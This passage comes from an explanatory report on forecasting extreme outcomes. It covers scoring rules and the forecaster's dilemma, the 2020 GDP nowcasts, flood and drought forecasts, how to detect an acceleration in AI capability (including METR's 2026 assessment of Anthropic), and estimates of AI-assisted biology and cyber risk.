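where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an R² of 0.62 and a forecast of 1.24, the chance of exceeding two standard deviations is 11%, nearly five times the usual 2.3%. Averaged over all forecasts, these probabilities come to exactly 2.3%. The extremes that are missing from the point forecasts are all present in the distributions, so a forecaster who publishes only the central estimate throws away the part most relevant to extremes.

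This works only if the assumed distribution is right far from the centre. One simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares a normal distribution with a Student t distribution that has five degrees of freedom and the same variance. The t distribution has *heavy tails*, meaning that very large values are much more common than under the normal distribution. The probability of a value more than two standard deviations above the mean is 2.3% under the normal distribution and 2.5% under the t distribution. For four standard deviations, the probabilities are about one in 32,000 and one in 560. A forecaster can't tell from a few dozen observations which distribution applies, yet the chance of a movement beyond four standard deviations differs between them by a factor of more than 50. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they extrapolate to AI behaviours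 too rare to appear in testing.

Heavy tails also change how much a forecaster should trust a surprising reading. If the target sometimes jumps but the measurement errors have thin tails, a very high reading probably reflects a real jump, and shrinking it by the usual proportion is too cautious. If the errors have heavy tails instead, the reading is probably a bad measurement and should get even less weight than usual. A single very high benchmark score for a new AI model could be a real jump or a bad measurement.

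The relation between proxy and target can also change at extreme values. If the proxy is a benchmark close to saturation, for example, the forecast understates the change by more than the formula implies. The forecast can also overstate the change if a crisis affects the proxy more than the target.

### Scores for extreme events

The simplest way to check a forecaster's warnings is to count hits and false alarms. The *hit rate* is the share of extreme events that the forecaster warned about, and the *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that were not followed by an extreme event.

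In 10,000 forecasts with an R² of 0.62, about 228 targets will be extreme, meaning more than 2 standard deviations above the mean. A forecaster who warns only when the point forecast exceeds 2 standard deviations issues about 55 warnings, of which 36 are correct. The hit rate is 16% and the false-alarm ratio is 35%. Lowering the threshold to 1.24 standard deviations catches about two thirds of the extremes, but nearly three quarters of the 577 warnings are false. Both thresholds use the same forecasts, and the right one depends on whether a missed event is worse than a false alarm.

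Forecasters who give probabilities need a different score. The *Brier score* for a threshold is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability that the target will exceed the threshold and o is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Raw scores for rare events look impressively small. Someone who always gives a probability of zero for a 2.3% event scores 0.023, where 0 is perfect, without forecasting anything. It is therefore better to report skill relative to always stating the event's long-run frequency. The table shows the Brier skill of the ideal predictive distribution when R² is 0.62.

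| Threshold (standard deviations) | How often the target exceeds it | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 0.34 |
| 1.64 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.24 |

Brier skill falls towards the extremes even though the proxy is equally informative across the whole range. Lower Brier skill for extreme values than for ordinary ones is therefore not evidence that a method fails for extremes.

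A single threshold ignores how far the target goes beyond it. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, and its threshold-weighted version, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, gives some thresholds more weight:

twCRPS(G, y) = ∫ w(z) (G(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

G(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecaster can focus the score on high values by setting w(z) to 1 above some level c and to 0 below it. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) gives an equivalent formula that is easy to calculate. It replaces every value below c with c, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies the ordinary CRPS.

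Suppose c is a time horizon of 64 hours, or 6 on the base-2 logarithmic scale. A cautious forecaster gives equal chances to 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours, and a confident one is certain that the horizon will not exceed 64. If the horizon turns out to be 32 hours, the cautious forecaster scores 0.31 and the confident one 0. If it turns out to be 256 hours, they score 0.81 and 2. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the cautious forecast has the better (lower) average score when 256 hours occurs more than about 21% of the time.

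Another version weights quantiles of the forecast distribution instead of thresholds. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes it as generally less useful because it doesn't focus on particular outcomes such as very high temperatures.

Weighted scores need data on extremes to work well. Lerch and colleagues simulated 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts, one with tails somewhat too light and one with tails much too light. As they raised the threshold, the weighted score increasingly favoured the worse forecast. If no outcome passes the threshold, the forecast that gave extremes the lowest probability scores best. With 14 time horizons and no jumps, that would be the forecast that ruled jumps out. In several of their simulations, ordinary unweighted scores identified the better forecast at least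 as well.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts of extremes only on the occasions when an extreme occurred gives misleading results, as Lerch and colleagues show with a simulation. Their target is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know, which explains one third of the variance (R² = 1/3), and a part that nobody can know. A perfect forecaster predicts the knowable part, an uninformed one always predicts the average, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 standard deviations to every perfect forecast. The table gives their mean squared errors.

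| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest outcomes. This follows from the smoothing formula. When the target is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67, so adding something to it helps. Forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after a disaster therefore have a reason to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

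Forecasts understate extreme outcomes less when the proxy is more informative. At an R² of 0.62, adding 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast would overshoot even the largest 5% of outcomes. Adding 0.8 would cut the mean squared error on those outcomes from 0.87 to 0.26, but raise it over all outcomes from 0.38 to 1.02. So someone who reviews old AI forecasts only after a model has beaten the trend will give too much credit to people who always expected more.

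Real forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US GDP growth from 1985 to 2011. For the current quarter, a model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time had a CRPS of 0.292, better than the 0.330 of a simple autoregression. In the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the autoregression scored slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659. For inflation, judging only the highest readings made all four models appear, implausibly, to forecast a year ahead better than the current quarter.

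Multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same effect. If g is the forecaster's honest probability density and w(y) is the weight, the best strategy is to report a density proportional to w(y)g(y). When the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the forecaster does best by giving ordinary outcomes zero probability. According to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022), statisticians introduced the threshold-weighted CRPS to avoid this problem. It weights thresholds instead of outcomes, so a forecaster who predicts disaster is still penalized when none occurs. On the GDP data, this score put the more flexible model ahead again for the current quarter, at 0.052 against 0.062.

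*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting past cases by outcome is misleading, because even well-calibrated forecasts will look too mild for the high outcomes. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem. For example, if someone gave a 20% chance of a jump on 50 occasions, about ten jumps should have followed. The hit rate has the same weakness as other scores restricted to extremes, since a forecaster who always warns of a jump gets a hit rate of 100%, so it is useful only alongside the false-alarm ratio.

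### GDP nowcasts in 2020

The pandemic produced much larger GDP changes than any in the data previously used to fit nowcasting models. US figures are annual rates, which show how much GDP would change if the quarter's growth rate continued for a year, so a 32.9% fall at an annual rate is a fall of about 9.5% in the quarter.

The New York and Atlanta Federal Reserve banks published competing nowcasts. The New York Fed used a dynamic factor model. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP and adds them up, using much of the same monthly data as the official statisticians.

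GDPNow missed the start of the collapse. The first official estimate showed GDP falling at a rate of 4.8% in the first quarter, 3.8 points worse than the model's final projection. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in Nowcasting GDP Growth* (2020) reports that this was easily the model's largest final error up to then. The model could not predict that rising infections would keep people at home.

By the end of the second quarter of 2020, the monthly data showed the collapse. On July 29, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model estimated the change in GDP at −32.1% (Xinhua, *US Atlanta Fed model projects Q2 GDP to contract*, 2020). The next day, the Bureau of Economic Analysis put it at −32.9% (*Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update*, 2020). The New York Fed's last nowcast for that quarter was −13.7% (FXStreet, *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%*, 2020).

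Forecasts of the rebound followed a similar pattern. *Q3 GDP Forecasts* (Calculated Risk, 2020) lists GDPNow at 32.0% on September 25 and the New York Fed at 14.1%. *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast edges lower to 13.8% for Q3* (Sengezer, 2020) reports the New York Fed's mid-October figure. The table includes a later rerun of the New York Fed's model after a redesign.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
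| First official estimate | −32.9% | +33.1% |
| GDPNow | −32.1% | +32.0% |
| New York Fed, at the time | −13.7% | +13.8% |
| New York Fed, redesigned and rerun | −36.6% | +24.9% |

The New York model captured 42% of the fall and 42% of the rebound. Smoothing would produce this pattern, although two quarters can't prove that it was the cause. GDPNow avoided this pattern at the end of the quarter, probably because many of its inputs are used to calculate GDP. A proxy that is used directly to calculate the target leaves much less to estimate.

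GDPNow still became much less accurate overall. CABE's *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), an Atlanta Fed presentation, reports that its final nowcasts missed by an average of 0.51 points from mid-2014 to 2019 and 2.20 from early 2020 to mid-2021. The average error of the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters rose less, from 0.52 to 1.58. People can use news about lockdowns and government payments before these affect monthly statistics, but the survey figure also has the advantage of averaging dozens of forecasts. Compared with individual forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey, GDPNow did especially badly only in the first and last quarters of 2020.

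A forecasting model can treat a jump as a change of trend. GDPNow did not forecast the sharp fall in one component, state and local governments' sales to other sectors, in the second quarter of 2021. It then extrapolated that fall and predicted an even larger one for the third quarter, when sales partly recovered.

It would be unfair to judge the New York model only by its error in the collapse. It missed the second quarter by 19.2 points, so a forecaster who predicted −50% every quarter would have beaten it that quarter. Relative to a constant forecast of 2% growth, its skill was about 0.70 in the second quarter and 0.61 in the third, far above the 0.09 that Giannone and colleagues found for their nowcast in calm years. These scores are high because a constant forecast is so inaccurate in a collapse that even a badly smoothed nowcast looks skilful by comparison. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts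 and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) also finds a striking difference in the model's predictive ability between phases of the business cycle. Evaluators should therefore always report separate results for expansions and recessions alongside the overall score.

The New York Fed stopped publishing its nowcast in September 2021. In a notice quoted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021), it attributed the decision to uncertainty around the pandemic and the resulting volatility of the data. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues explain in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (2023) that the fluctuations had made the model hard to estimate.

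The redesigned model returned two years later. It lets volatility change over time and uses distributions that allow for outliers, so that one enormous surprise doesn't distort how it treats ordinary ones. It also has a "COVID" factor that is active only from March to September 2020. The New York Fed reran it week by week on the data available in 2020. In early May, after employers reported 20.2 million job losses for April, the estimate for the second quarter fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because GDP can't fall by more than 100%. The usual relation between employment and GDP evidently didn't hold during the shutdown, and relying on it made the forecast far too extreme. Later data brought the estimate back to −36.6%.

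The final errors of 3.7 and 8.2 points are much smaller than those of the original model. But the rerun is not a true hindcast, because nobody in early 2020 would have known to add a factor for those seven months. The uncertainty ranges were also far too narrow. At the end of each quarter, the range meant to contain the outcome with 68% probability was less than three points wide. If each range was centred on the estimate and the distribution was roughly normal, the outcomes were about 2.6 and 6 standard deviations from the estimates.

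### Floods and droughts

Hydrologists can test forecasts against many more extremes because they can pool thousands of rivers. Du, Pechlivanidis and Clemenzi (2022), in *How does the seasonal forecast quality of hydrological extremes vary*, used hindcasts for about 35,400 European river basins from 1993 to 2015. A hydrological model turned seasonal weather forecasts into weekly river flows. They calculated Brier skill for flows below the 10th percentile and above the 90th and 95th, with the usual frequency of such flows as the baseline. They concluded that the extremes were well predicted overall, though results varied by region, starting month and lead time.

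Their abstract gives no skill values and no comparison with ordinary flows, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts get worse in the extremes. Forecasts normally lose some skill for rarer events, as the Brier table shows, so only a larger loss than that would suggest that these forecasts contain less information about extremes.

The result also describes potential skill, which is skill measured against the hydrological model's own simulation of past flows. The companion presentation, *Assessing the seasonal forecast performance of hydrological extremes over Europe* (Du, Pechlivanidis and Clemenzi, 2022), explains that the hindcasts were scored this way. Skill is usually lower against measured flows, as van Dijk and colleagues found. The drop could well be larger in floods if the model misses something that matters mainly then, such as water spilling onto a flood plain.

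Du and colleagues evaluated low flows in low-flow periods and high flows in high-flow periods. This is harmless if the periods are fixed seasons, but choosing them by the observed flow would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Slides on seasonal forecasting by Pechlivanidis, published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, compare how predictable droughts and floods are in different types of river basin. Both get harder to predict at longer lead times, and the differences in their predictability are related to features such as groundwater, lakes and how quickly a river responds to rain. In terms of the store with memory, a drought in a groundwater-fed river develops from a low initial state that forecasters can measure weeks ahead, whereas a flood on a river that responds quickly to rain depends mostly on inputs that haven't arrived yet.

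## Detecting a sudden acceleration in AI capability

If AI progress speeds up and stays fast, a forecast based on the old trend becomes less accurate every month. Forecasters want to notice such a change early, but at first it looks the same as a few unusually good models in a row.

### Fitting a line with one bend

A common way to look for an acceleration is a *piecewise linear* fit, which allows a trend line to change slope once:

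C = a + bt + d × max(0, t − τ) + e

C is a model's capability score, t its release date, τ the date of the bend and e the scatter. The slope is b before the bend and b + d after it. For any given τ, least squares estimates a, b and d. The forecaster tries many values of τ, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and raises an alarm if the ratio (b + d)/b exceeds a chosen threshold.

Because the forecaster picks the bend after seeing the data, the fit will find whichever bend best suits the scatter, even if progress was perfectly steady. The risk is greatest near the end of the series, where only a few models determine the new slope. If the old line is well known and m models a year appear with a scatter of σ, the new slope has a standard error of roughly

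σ√(3 / (mT³))

after T years. With eight leading models a year and a scatter of 0.05 capability units, that is 0.24 units a year after three months and 0.09 after six. The best models usually gain about 0.55 units a year, so a doubling of the pace is only a little more than two standard errors after three months but more than six after half a year.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Capability grew at 0.55 units a year, then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of them. The researchers estimated capability from the benchmark scores alone, as for the ECI, and fitted the bent line mainly to the leading models.

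Under moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times that level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The formula above predicts a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4, because T has to grow in proportion to σ^(2/3) to keep the standard error constant. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

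The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time. A fourfold acceleration took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one, although a larger change should be much easier to see. Perhaps many of the early alarms went off by chance, regardless of the true pace.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues describe the method as fairly ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

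Real data are probably harder to interpret than the simulated data, because developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Individual scores are also uncertain. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4 points, a range equal to about half a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

### What an alarm is worth

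Bayes' rule gives the probability that an acceleration is real once the alarm has gone off. If p is the probability before the alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(acceleration | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the method detects 90% of real accelerations. The table gives the probability that an alarm is correct for three starting probabilities of an acceleration and for the lowest, average and highest false-alarm rates in the simulations.

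| Probability before the alarm | f = 14% | f = 38% | f = 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

At the average false-alarm rate, someone who thought an acceleration unlikely should still think so after an alarm. The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence, because it lowers a starting probability of 10% to about 2%.

A detection rate of 90% may be too high. If the true ratio of the slopes is exactly 2 and the threshold is also 2, the estimated ratio will fall below the threshold about half the time. With a detection rate of 50%, an alarm raises a starting probability of 10% to only 13%, and no alarm lowers it to 8%. Repeating the test a month later adds little information, since nearly all the data are the same.

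If the probability of a doubled pace is only 21% after an alarm, the alarm can still improve a forecast. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error then assumes a growth rate 21% of the way from the old pace to the doubled one. Switching fully to the doubled pace would be much worse than ignoring the alarm.

### The break in spring 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the procedure on real scores, it put the bend in April 2024, or in March according to the caption of their plot. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the bend and 0.689 units per year after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just under their threshold of 2, so it did not trigger an alarm. But both slopes are too uncertain for the difference between 1.95 and 2 to matter.

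One estimate, based on a conversion to time horizons, is that the doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. METR's original study found a possible drop from seven months to four in 2024, which would be a 1.75-fold speedup. Epoch AI estimates the acceleration in METR's series at 40% and dates it to October 2024. These results only partly corroborate each other, because they are based on many of the same AI models.

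The spring date is odd because the bend comes several months before the reasoning models that supposedly caused it. The fitted line has to be continuous, which could explain the early date. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a steeper slope, the line can only fit the jump by bending too early, by roughly the size of the jump divided by the change in slope. A jump of 0.15 units would move the bend 0.15/0.337 ≈ 0.45 years earlier, from September to April.

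Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, measured how well each predicted later results, and repeated this as more data became available. It judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. One kind was piecewise linear, with a bend added only if the better fit outweighed a penalty for the extra parameters.

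Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it tested: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models described all three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

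The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a statistical test could easily have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The 2024 acceleration may therefore have been much weaker in other kinds of work.

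### The cost of keeping the old slope

Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the trend up to the start of September 2024 and compared the forecast with the following year's models. They deliberately chose the worst possible date for this test, because reasoning models were about to appear. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after October was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

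A small error in capability can be a large one in the time horizon. Suppose a forecaster keeps the slope of 0.352 for a year after the true slope has risen to 0.689. The capability forecast will be 0.337 units too low, or about eight ECI points. Ho and colleagues' conversion multiplies this by 3.69 and takes the exponential:

exp(3.69 × 0.337) ≈ 3.5

The forecast horizon is therefore too short by a factor of about 3.5. After three months, the factor would have been only 1.4, so a method that detects the change within a quarter avoids most of the error. A forecaster who doubles the slope because of a false alarm will overestimate the horizon by a factor of about 3.5 after a year.

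The September forecast did better than this calculation suggests, probably because the data up to that month already included some of the faster growth after the fitted bend. The hindcast may also overstate the forecast's accuracy if the capability scores came from a fit that included later benchmark results.

### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

Individual forecasters also have to judge whether a result reflects chance or a new trend. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

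METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On March 5, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, provided anyone could still measure it.

If her original distribution was roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, it had a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings and implied a less than 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. Either that distribution was too narrow or the revision was too large.

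The new measurement alone doesn't justify a forecast of 100 hours. Cotra's original median implied a doubling time of a little over five months. Starting from 12 hours, ten more months at that pace gives about 44 hours, while a four-month doubling time gives 68. Reaching 100 hours requires a doubling time of 3.3 months, so she must have raised her estimate of the pace as well as the starting value. The new measurement was also very uncertain.

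Cotra also cited Opus 4.6's success on 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, although it solved only four of them reliably. Another piece of evidence was that agents had written a browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Both were specified very precisely, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary work.

So far the revised forecast looks more accurate than the original. If GPT-6 Astra really had a horizon of 40 hours in early September, and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months continues, the longest horizon at the end of December will be about 85 hours. That is much closer to 100 than to 24, though METR has changed its tasks since Cotra made both forecasts.

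Cotra also gives a reason why time horizons might accelerate without any change in underlying progress. People can usually divide a months-long project into smaller pieces, but a one-hour task is very hard to divide. If agents that can handle 80-hour tasks can also divide and coordinate larger projects, their measured horizon could rise very quickly. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a large project well may itself take months.

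### METR's report on Anthropic

The newest claim of an acceleration concerns only Anthropic. METR investigated inside the company and published its results on November 5, 2026. In conclusions quoted by Zvi, METR's staff estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the truth were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

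Growth would differ widely across that range. If the time horizon previously doubled every four months, it would grow 15-fold in a year at 1.3 times the old pace, 64-fold at twice the pace and 512-fold at three times. The comparison period starts around spring 2024, when the trend first accelerated, so METR is describing a second acceleration on top of the first.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own capability index. The 95% interval around that figure excludes steady growth, but it would be too narrow if someone chose October 2025 as the dividing line after seeing where the scores began to rise.

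METR attributes most of today's acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. AI assistance may therefore have sustained an acceleration that something else started. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

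Staff opinions are weak evidence for the size of the effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these informal polls very little weight. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and question framing.

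Outsiders cannot check most of the remaining evidence because Anthropic redacted it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can reasonably treat METR's estimate as an informed judgement by people who saw the data, but others have not been able to reproduce it.

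Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

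*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the research speed-up from AI below a threshold of 2, but that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

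### Why the public index looks steadier

Epoch's index of public models shows no comparable acceleration. Its gain of 14 points a year since late 2024 still fit the trend well in September 2026. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index is only 17% higher. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported for METR's newer tasks is only slightly shorter than the earlier figure of four months.

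Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Anthropic's internal Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training between July and October, and none is public. Zvi argues that once these models are included, progress can no longer be described as steady apart from a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, though that description can still fit the public models alone. The internal models have a modest effect on the estimate. Infobae reports that Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models.

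A constant delay between training and release only postpones when an acceleration appears in public models. Suppose the pace at the frontier doubled in October 2025 and models came out four months after Anthropic had internal results. The public index should then have started to climb faster in February 2026 and stood about eight points above its old trend by September. Internal models can account for the whole difference only if the delay grew, perhaps because companies held back their strongest models.

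Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. If the industry's best models steadily gain 14 points a year and one company's models gain only ten, that company falls about six points behind in 19 months, the length of METR's comparison period. To catch up over the next year, it would have to gain about 20 points, double its earlier pace, even though the frontier had not accelerated.

Ho and colleagues' capability scores give this explanation some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (1.81 against 1.77), but Claude Opus 4 later scored 2.26 against 2.51 for OpenAI's o3, a gap of about six ECI points. The general score may have underrated Opus 4, because Anthropic's models are relatively strong at software. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

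Higher spending could also explain the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but a company can also spend more on experiments, data and researchers. Earlier progress also depended on rising budgets, so Anthropic could have doubled the pace this way only if its spending had grown considerably faster than before. METR had data on staff numbers and computing, but the analysis is redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much these contributed.

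In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. Such a one-off increase would raise capability once without changing the later pace. Over a short period, a fitted line can't distinguish this from a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally gains 14 points a year and jumps by an extra seven in the middle of a one-year window. A line fitted to that year has a slope of 24.5 points a year, or 1.75 times the old pace. After another year at the old pace, a line fitted to both years has a slope about 1.3 times the old pace.

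These explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its growth should slow to the industry's pace now that it has caught up. If one large training run caused most of the rise, the estimated ratio should shrink as new models come out. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, growth should stay fast or speed up further, and this should be visible in Epoch's index once companies release the models they now use internally. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. Outsiders could fit the line themselves if they had dated scores for the unreleased models and their predecessors on the same benchmarks.

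## Forecasting risk indicators and rare harms

Even a correct forecast of AI capability doesn't tell anyone how much harm to expect. Harm from deliberate misuse also depends on how many people try to cause it, how often they try and how well their targets defend themselves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat it as a product:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

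AI could change all four factors, and outsiders can't observe any of them well. In cybercrime, for example, attackers rarely publicise their failures. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report the attacks they notice.

The worst harms are also rare. If a type of attack has not happened in 20 years, its true rate could still be as high as 0.15 a year (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Suppose the rate is 0.02 a year and AI raises it fivefold, to 0.1. The chance of no attack in the next five years is still 61%, so a forecaster who waits for attacks may learn almost nothing about a large increase in risk. Forecasters therefore start from faster measurements, such as tests of AI models, and must work out how these relate to harm.

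### Laboratory knowledge and laboratory work

AI models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues gave models and expert virologists questions about practical problems in virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. Such scores led to fears that AI could teach beginners to make dangerous viruses.

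*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. In one group, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous requests.

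Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together these represent the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) predicted the completion rates before the results were known.

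| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: completes all three tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Result: completes all three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Result: grows cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%.

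Some results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates the improvement on a typical task of this kind at a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). But the researchers chose this analysis only after they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

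A written test leaves out much of what a beginner needs. A beginner may waste a week following a wrong answer, where an expert could spot the error and ask a better question. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better at showing how to handle cells. Some of the gap may instead come from how people used the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

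The test score is therefore a poor surrogate for what a beginner can do, and the ability to write a plan probably is too. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Completed experiments would rise fivefold too only if the people who needed AI to write the plan were as good at lab work as those who could write it unaided, and they are probably worse. The two studies used different tasks, but the upper limit of 2.62 in the trial suggests that much of the advantage in planning is lost in the laboratory.

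At the forecasters' predicted rate, about 21 people in the AI group should have finished, but four did, a difference far too large to be chance. The forecasters also implied that AI would multiply success by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. They clearly misjudged how hard the work was, but may or may not have misjudged how much AI would help.

The result can't be applied to newer models. GPT-5 came out two weeks before the trial ended, and the best public models gained roughly 14 ECI points over the following year. Beginners are also getting more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. This trial was published six months after its last session, so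 even if it were repeated promptly, developers would have replaced the tested models by the time the results came out.

### Cyber capability and real attacks

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, and tests of AI's hacking ability resemble the real activity more closely than biological tests do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses METR's method to estimate 80% time horizons on tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

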